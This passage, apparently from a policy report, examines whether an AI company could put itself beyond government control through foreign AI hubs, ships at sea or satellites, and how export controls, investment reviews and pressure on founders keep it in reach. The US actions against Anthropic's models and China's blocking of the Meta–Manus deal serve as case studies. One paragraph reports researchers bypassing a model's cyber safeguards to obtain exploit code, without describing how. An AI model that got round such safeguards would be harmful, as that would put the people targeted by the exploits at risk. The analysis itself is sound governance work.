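Saudi Arabia wants to offer companies something similar. On 14 April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the draft provides for three kinds of hub and for data centres that hold a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. A "private hub" would be operated only by the foreign government, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The other two kinds would let commercial operators serve foreign customers, whose data would come under a foreign state's law.

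Some analysts thought the law had another purpose. Before Washington dropped its chip restrictions, they told Computer Weekly that embassy status might help Saudi Arabia get chips it could not otherwise import. Sending chips to an American data centre under American law would look less like exporting them.

The draft does not seem to have become law yet. The consultation closed in May 2025, and in June 2026 the latest available account, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), described the text as still under review. That blog is a weak source, but there is no sign of a final text since. The law would take effect 60 days after official publication.

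Even if Saudi Arabia adopts rules that let foreign law govern a computing hub on its territory, a company there would only exchange one state's law for another's. An American company in a hub under American law would still be within reach of American courts. It could look for a more lenient state to sponsor its hub, perhaps a small one that wanted the fees. But Saudi Arabia would still control the roads, power lines and land, and the small state could do little to challenge that control.

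### The sea

No state owns the high seas, so they appeal to people who want to avoid government control. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives these people less freedom there than they might expect. The United States has not joined the Convention, but it accepts most of the rules described here as customary law.

The rules at sea depend on the distance from shore. Within 12 nautical miles, a coastal state has sovereignty much as it does on land. Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, it has an exclusive economic zone. Under Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it alone may build or authorise artificial islands in that zone, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over them. An artificial island does not count as territory and has no territorial waters. In 2019 an American bitcoin investor and his Thai partner lived for a few weeks in a small floating home off Phuket, by their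 own account just outside Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai navy removed it, and the couple fled.

Building artificial islands beyond 200 miles is one of the freedoms of the high seas listed in Article 87, but these freedoms belong to states. The water there is usually thousands of metres deep, so the company's data centre would almost certainly have to float. It would then probably count as a ship and need a flag. Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas sails under one state's flag and, with a few exceptions, is under that state's exclusive jurisdiction.

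A company operating from a ship could choose which country's flag to fly, and many shipowners already register in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands for lower taxes and lighter rules. A small flag state would be unlikely to send police to the middle of the Pacific, but it could let another country board the ship. In 2004 all three countries signed agreements that allow the United States to board their ships if it suspects them of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If the flag state does not answer a boarding request within a few hours, its silence counts as consent. The agreements do not cover AI, but the United States could ask for new ones that do.

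Sailing without a flag would be worse, because Article 110 allows any state's warship to board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can lose the protection of both. States disagree about what may happen after boarding. Some think the warship's state needs a further connection to the ship before it can arrest anyone, while the United States holds that any state may apply its own law to a stateless vessel.

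Fuel would be a problem too. A floating one-gigawatt data centre powered by gas plants with 50% efficiency would use a standard tanker of liquefied gas (about 174,000 cubic metres) roughly every three weeks. It would also need spare chips, engineers, food and either a submarine cable or a satellite link. The ports and telecom companies that supply these are all in some state's territory.

Governments have used this dependence before. In the 1960s pirate radio stations broadcast to Britain from ships and old forts outside its waters. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime for British people to work for the stations, supply them or advertise on them, and most closed within days.

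Roy Bates, a former British army major, was one of those who had come to the forts for pirate radio. He occupied a wartime gun platform about 12 kilometres off the Suffolk coast and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 an English court found that it had no jurisdiction over a shooting incident there, because the platform lay outside the three-mile limit that then applied. Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them, and no state has recognised Sealand.

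In 2000 young entrepreneurs founded HavenCo on the platform. They offered to host data beyond the reach of governments and banned only a few things, such as spam and child pornography. The press loved it, but HavenCo had only around ten customers at its peak. Most were online casinos, which could get a gambling licence and a better connection in the Caribbean. A customer's owners, bank accounts and users were on land anyway, so a court trying to stop a business could go after those.

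HavenCo depended on Britain for its internet connection and supplies, but Britain never had to use that leverage because the company failed on its own. The founders fell out with the Bates family, who took over the business in 2002, and one founder, Ryan Lackey, told a hackers' conference in 2003 that the project had failed. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008. The founders had gone to sea to avoid governments but, as in the bargain Vernon described, ended up subject to their host's decisions. That host was a self-declared royal family, and the founders had no treaty or court to turn to.

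### Orbit

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continually supervise them. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. But CounterPunch's opinion piece also mentioned moving AI infrastructure off the planet, "mostly beyond the control of ANY government", though perhaps only decades from now.

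A company trying to escape US control would be worse off on an American-registered satellite than in Finland, because the United States has jurisdiction over the satellite and needs no other state's consent to act. The company could try to have another state register its satellites, but US citizens and companies need an American licence to launch even from abroad. The state whose territory or launch site the company used would also remain liable for any damage, and would want some control in return.

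Physical enforcement is harder, since no government can send police to a satellite. A government can order the operator's staff on the ground to switch the satellite off, and arrest them if they refuse. If the staff have fled, it can jam the satellite's signals, close its ground stations or block the launch of replacements. The United States, Russia, China and India have all shot down satellites of their own. Shooting down thousands would be expensive and would fill the orbit with debris, so a large constellation might survive some attempts to shut it down, although it would still slowly wear out.

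Companies have asked US regulators for permission to build constellations on that scale:

| Company | What it proposed or launched | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to 1 million satellites at 500–1,002 km | Approved with conditions, November 2026 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 satellites at 600–850 km | Application accepted for review, March 2026; one test satellite in orbit |
| Blue Origin | Up to 51,600 satellites at 500–1,800 km | Application filed, March 2026 |
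| Google | Research project, long-term design of 81-satellite clusters | One test satellite launched, October 2026 |

SpaceX has made the most progress with regulators. The Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses radio use, approved SpaceX's Starmind project for 1 million data center satellites on 25 November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had objected. About 17,000 satellites are operating now.

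The approval covers radio frequencies for backup links, tracking and commands, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. That is less than the headlines suggested, and SpaceX must supply more documents before it uses some of the higher orbits. The company must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by November 2040, or it could lose the authorisation. SpaceX hopes to start sooner, and its stock-market filing gives 2028 as the earliest date, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*.

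SpaceX's first design for an orbital data centre satellite carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment and is wider than a Boeing 747, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. SpaceX would need more than 8,600 of these satellites to match the New Carlisle data centre, which is about half the number of all satellites operating today.

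The machines now in orbit are far smaller. Starcloud's satellite, launched in November 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, and the company's next satellite is due in 2027, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Google's satellite has four of its own AI chips and about one kilowatt of solar power, a millionth of what New Carlisle can draw. Google wants to learn how radiation, heat and the stress of launch affect the chips. China also put a computing satellite into orbit in September 2026.

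Cost is the main obstacle to orbital data centres. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that Google thinks orbital AI clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. Prices are now between $1,500 and $2,900, so they would have to fall by a factor of 7 to 15. A Gartner analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) says "the economics do not work", because of launch prices and the difficulty of cooling chips in a vacuum. Blue Origin answers that demand for AI is growing faster than people can build for it on Earth. Cheap reusable rockets could prove the sceptics wrong, but probably not in time for a company that wants to escape a government this decade.

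Lasers may weaken the FCC's power over satellite companies, because it licenses radio and not light. According to the FCC's (2026) request for comment on the application, SpaceX's satellites would rely mainly on laser links to one another and to Starlink, the company's internet constellation. A company that used lasers for everything would need less from the FCC, but users on the ground would still have to reach the satellites. Starmind would connect to Earth through Starlink, which needs radio licences in the countries where it operates, and a laser ground station also has to be in some country's territory.

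SpaceX is already disputing how far American law applies in orbit. SpaceX (2026) replied to critics of Starmind that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, does not apply to satellites in space. This is an ordinary dispute over one statute, and SpaceX argued its case to an American regulator because it wanted an American licence.

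Governments can exert much more control through launches. Starcloud's satellite and Google's both went up on SpaceX rockets, although Google competes with SpaceX in AI. Google's satellite was launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base, a US military site in California.

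## Export controls on chips, model weights and access to models

To reach any of these places, a company would first have to get its chips or model weights out of the United States, and the government's most direct power over that is export control. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They work well for chips, which have to be physically shipped, but less well for model weights. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover someone abroad who only uses a model over the internet.

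### How the regulations work

A company first has to find out whether the regulations cover its item. They cover everything in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover some foreign goods, either because controlled American parts make up enough of their value (usually more than 25%) or because they were made with American technology.

The company then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. The main test is a score, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is on the list. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Items not on the list go into a residual class, EAR99, and exporters can send them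 to most countries without a licence.

Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. An exporter needs one to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or the Gulf states, but generally not to Britain, France or Japan. An unlisted item also needs a licence if the exporter knows it will be used for certain purposes, such as helping to build a missile. The exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

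Export controls can apply to transfers within the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the regulations treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States or has refugee status or asylum there.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which is usually secret and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and that public rules often follow. Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, and a public rule followed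 in October. In April 2025 another letter stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to stay within the public rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

### A company that ships its own chips

US regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, so a company that moves its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them, even though it still owns them. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists this definition among those that BIS applied to Anthropic in June 2026. If Google flew its own processors from Iowa to Finland, it would be exporting them, and if it later moved them from Finland to Saudi Arabia, it would be re-exporting them, which can also require a licence.

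The move to Finland would probably be legal, however, because the existing rules would restrict a company's move to Saudi Arabia but not to Finland. To stop it, Commerce would have to write a new rule or send is-informed letters to the company and to Amazon, Microsoft and the other owners of the chips it rents. Commerce could send the letters within a day.

Is-informed letters blocking a company's departure would have a weaker legal basis than a letter about China. The regulations allow these letters for specified dangers, such as a risk that an item will reach a weapons programme or the military intelligence service of a listed country. An American company's data centre in Finland does not obviously pose either risk. Redwood Research's premise that the president can already block a departure is therefore right about how fast he could act, but it is less certain that a court would uphold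 the order.

### Cutting off a company that has left

Commerce can also put a company that is already abroad on the Entity List, which names foreign companies, universities and people. Anyone who wants to send a listed company the items its listing covers, usually everything under the regulations, then needs a licence, and BIS refuses most applications. Commerce can list a company that has broken no law if a committee of several departments judges its activities contrary to American security or foreign policy.

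The Entity List alone would not stop a Taiwanese factory from selling chips to the company. To block such sales, Commerce uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes its chips with American machines and design software, so if Commerce applies the rule to a customer, TSMC needs an American licence to supply it, even if the chips never enter the United States.

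Huawei's case shows that the foreign direct product rule can restrict a company far more than the Entity List alone. The US Commerce Department put the Chinese company on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei went on buying chips from TSMC. In May 2020 Commerce extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. TSMC took no new orders from it and stopped deliveries that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and in 2024 it emerged that chips TSMC had made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The rule set Huawei back about three years, and the company lost much of its phone business, but it survived because it had the support of a large state and a chip industry at home. An AI company in Norway or Saudi Arabia would have no domestic chip supplier.

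A person who deliberately breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that shipped $10 billion of chips without a licence could owe $20 billion.

BIS can also ban a company from receiving American goods. In April 2018 it banned ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had supplied Iran and then lied about disciplining the staff involved. Less than four weeks later ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. After a request from President Xi, President Trump asked his officials to help save the company. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and BIS lifted the ban in July. The ban was effective, but another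 government was able to negotiate its removal, and a host state could try to do the same for an AI company.

### The control on model weights

The control list did not cover model weights until January 2025, when the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule in its last days in office. The rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed passes that threshold in about a month. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. The entry left out models that anyone can download, because nobody can contain weights once they are public (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

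Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Published accounts disagree about whether the rule was then rescinded. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of non-enforcement, and Reddie lists 4E091 as an entry that BIS does not enforce. Most likely, the text remains in the regulations but officials do not enforce it.

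No general US licence requirement for model weights seems to be in force as of December 2026. The United States had prepared one but dropped it. A company that copied its weights to a server in France would probably break no export rule that BIS enforces, unless it had already received a letter requiring a licence. Copying is so quick that the government would have to send the letter before it had any visible reason to do so. A home state that wants to rely on this power should therefore have a standing rule on weights.

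### The order of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department first used export controls against a particular frontier model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for use in defence.

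Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. In the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran that test itself, but outsiders could repeat it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

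On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in San Francisco.

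Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for an item that poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its section 4817 power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

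Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers' software called the model automatically, without anyone logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that these customers might have to trace every internal tool that passed requests to the model and find out which foreign employees could use it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

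Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after that. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

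A third letter followed on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls, and neither model needed a licence any longer, according to his words quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Some accounts wrongly suggest that Mythos 5 remained under control. S&P Global (2026), for example, wrote in July that Commerce had only partially reversed the restriction. Mythos 5 did stay limited to selected organisations, but Anthropic had never offered it to the general public. The company kept widening that group in coordination with the government, without legally needing a licence for each new user.

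Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it blocked more harmless requests too.

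Ten days before the first letter, the president had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the scheme.

This case is the best available evidence of how much control a home state has over a frontier company. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and its legal basis doubtful, but obeyed the same evening. The case is weaker evidence about a company that has decided to leave, because Anthropic wanted to stay in business in America and was preparing to sell shares there.

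### Whether the order was lawful

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website in June 2026. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States access counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that a user of Fable sees neither its weights nor its code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

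Commerce could reply that access gives the technology away gradually, through distillation. A rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the regulations already let companies give compiled programs to foreign employees in America, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from those programs. If that possibility does not make sharing a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer from Fable a release.

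Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a listed item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This would support a control on those answers, but Lutnick restricted the entire model and did not name any listed item that it helped to produce. The objectors seem to have the better case on remote use, but that would not help a company trying to leave. It would copy its weights to a foreign server, and Rozenshtein considers weights the part of an AI system that fits export control law most cleanly.

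Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software and technology. According to Harvard Law Review, this gives Anthropic a plausible claim to exemption, since Fable was available to the public. That seems generous, because software normally counts as published when the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, and Anthropic's customers could obtain only Fable's answers. The exemption is a much better fit for a company that lets anyone download its weights. A company could therefore take its model out of export control by giving it to everyone, including its rivals and foreign armies. Few shareholders would want that, but founders who feared their own government more than their competitors might threaten to do it.

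The free-speech objection goes back to the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an export licence. He sued, with help from the digital-rights group EFF, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two to one. The panel held that source code can be speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadlines.

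EFF now makes a similar argument about AI models. *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. Another appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech. But the *Bernstein* panel had limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers write partly to explain ideas to one another. Model weights are produced by training rather than written by programmers, and people can't read them as an explanation of ideas.

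The panel's concern about discretion, however, applies well to the June order, because Lutnick imposed the controls until further notice and gave no criteria for lifting them. A court might strike down an order like this even if it decided that the government can restrict dangerous models.

Commerce also skipped the usual procedure. In a letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters did not need one. The 2018 Act partly supports him, since it exempts most Commerce actions under it from the general law on rulemaking.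 But the exemption does not explain how Commerce could rely on section 4817 without following the steps it requires. Mayer Brown points to a more orderly alternative, a temporary category on the control list called 0Y521, in which BIS could publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

Finally, the order was much broader than the danger it cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, under any name, as Commerce could point out, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

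No court appears to have decided any of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the suit.

### New rules on remote access

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 the US House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could act where the use of an item might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in foreign data centres, but the House text also covers software and technology, so BIS might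 be able to apply it to models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* favours a broader definition of cloud infrastructure services than the one in the Senate version.

The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. In early December, several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

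On 16 November, before Congress had acted, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which took effect immediately. Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to the Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. A company that planned to build in Malaysia would therefore face more American control than before. Because the rule is about rented chips, it leaves open whether a foreigner who uses a model is receiving an export.

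### Where the controls fail

R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that an inspector can visit. A user of an online model needs only an account, software that disguises a user's location is cheap, and an American can forward an answer to anyone. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could block foreigners without also blocking Americans, but a government can still restrict a model by cutting off everyone. In June, the US government stopped all public use of Fable 5 with a letter to one company. American hospitals, banks and software firms lost the model as well, and a government would find it hard to keep up such a ban for long.

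Once somebody has copied model weights abroad, BIS can't recall them or easily prove how many copies exist, but it can forbid Americans to deal with whoever has them.

Chips are easier to trace, yet smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them to China. A typical method is to buy servers through a company in Southeast Asia, declare that they will stay there, and then send them on. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted Nvidia chips. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The investigation was still going on in November 2026, under the Justice Department. By the time such a case ends, the chips may be a generation or two old.

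BIS has few people for this work. Its enforcement budget was $122 million in 2026, when it asked Congress for $301 million. It has therefore relied heavily on chip makers to police their own customers. Nvidia said at the end of November that some cloud companies abroad would have to use its technology to track where chips are. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* reports that Nvidia has also indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. A proposed Chip Security Act would make location tracking compulsory. Tracking would be more useful against a frontier company than against ordinary smugglers, because it would show a large number of chips moving at once.

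The most important gap in export controls is that they don't cover a company that exports nothing. Suppose a company built a superintelligence in Texas, sold access to nobody, and let only American citizens and permanent residents work with it. It would need no export licence, however dangerous the system was. It could use the system to trade on financial markets or design a successor, and export law would apply only if it sent controlled technology to a foreigner. The Commerce Department could make a company exclude its foreign researchers, as it briefly did at Anthropic. That would slow the work, but the remaining staff could continue, and the government would need a different power to stop them.

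## Controls on people, company sales and money

A company that has moved its technology out of its home state still has founders with passports and families, owners who want to sell their shares, and a bank that handles its payments. The home state can act against any of them. In 2026 China pressured the founders and the buyer of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. This case is the closest so far to a real test of whether relocating puts a company beyond its home state's control.

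### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It runs on other companies' models. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and set up a Singapore company around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media praised it as a symbol of national innovation.

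That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect. The US Treasury then investigated Benchmark under new rules restricting American investment in Chinese AI. A source told AFP that Butterfly Effect had planned to move only a small team to Singapore, and that the investigation was the main reason it moved everything. In mid-2025 the company laid off dozens of employees in Beijing and Wuhan, relocated its core staff and blocked Chinese users. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

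On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then Manus had moved its headquarters and staff and changed its customers and owners. This was close to the easiest kind of relocation, because Manus had no large data centres to move.

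### The order to unwind the sale

Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, data and investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. They attended, although both lived in Singapore.

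Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials then questioned the two men about investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. The report cites three people with knowledge of the matter. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of it. China could have imposed a formal ban, because its exit law lets the authorities stop a citizen whose departure might endanger national security. Even without one, a founder already in Beijing would probably treat the advice as an order.

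In a one-line decision published on 27 April, the NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

The office used the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 2021. As Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal*, a foreign investor must file before it takes control of a business in a sensitive field, such as important information technology. Control can mean owning more than half the shares or being able to influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has up to three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, they can order the buyer to give up the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

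Chinese law also covers indirect investment in China, which could include an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. In Chambers' reconstruction, officials treated Manus as one continuous project that had begun in China, and the sale as an indirect purchase of that project. The word "project" supports that reading, though the office gave no reasons. Nobody could test it in court, because the law makes these decisions final.

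Export controls would have been the more natural tool, but China's list of controlled technologies had no entry for AI agents or large language models. Export controls also would not have let officials reverse a completed sale, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) points out. The security review did not require officials to name a controlled technology.

### Why Meta and Manus obeyed

Chinese police can't act in Singapore or California. Morgan Lewis argues that such an order is only as enforceable as the parties' remaining ties to China, and in this case they had several. Two founders were in Beijing, and the company may still have had a legal entity in China. Morgan Lewis says the company had dissolved its Chinese entity, but AFP reported in August that Butterfly Effect was still registered there.

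Meta had more at stake in China than Manus was worth. Advertisers in China brought it about $18 billion in revenue in 2024, nine times the price of the deal, even though China blocks its main apps. According to CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, a company that defies a review decision also gets an adverse entry in China's national credit system, and several government departments may then act against it together.

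On the day of the order Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law". By June it was unwinding the deal. It cut Manus staff off from its internal data and told its own employees not to start new projects on Manus (Stan 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The unwinding was difficult because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and the investors had already received their money (Gordon 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). On 11 August Manus announced the separation and told users that some data created since the sale had to be deleted (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). It resumed independent operations on 1 September.

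Some of Manus's former investors bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, but Benchmark did not take part. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) cites a person close to Manus as saying that the Chinese technology company Tencent had acquired Benchmark's old stake and become the largest shareholder. The company does not appear to have published its new share structure, so this claim rests on that one source. In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan to turn Manus into a joint venture incorporated in China, but there is no confirmation that this happened.

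Manus is still based in Singapore, and its founding team still runs it. The two founders appeared at a product launch there in September, so whatever restriction they were under had evidently ended. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* cites press reports that value the company at $4 billion, twice what Meta paid. The company is now hiring a team to build products for China (Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*), and Xiao has registered a wholly owned software company in Beijing (UDN's *拓陸市場？*). China removed the American owner without bringing the company home, so American ownership seems to have been what it cared about.

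The Manus case is mostly discouraging for a frontier company that wants to leave its home state's jurisdiction. Manus had few people and little equipment to move, yet China still undid its sale to a large American company. But China had let Manus operate from Singapore for about half a year and stepped in only after the sale. The founders also went to Beijing when officials called them there. Morgan Lewis accepts that China would find it much harder to reach founders with no personal ties to the country and a buyer with no business there. An American company would find such ties to its own country harder to cut, since most of its investors, big customers and cloud suppliers are American.

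### China's other limits in 2026

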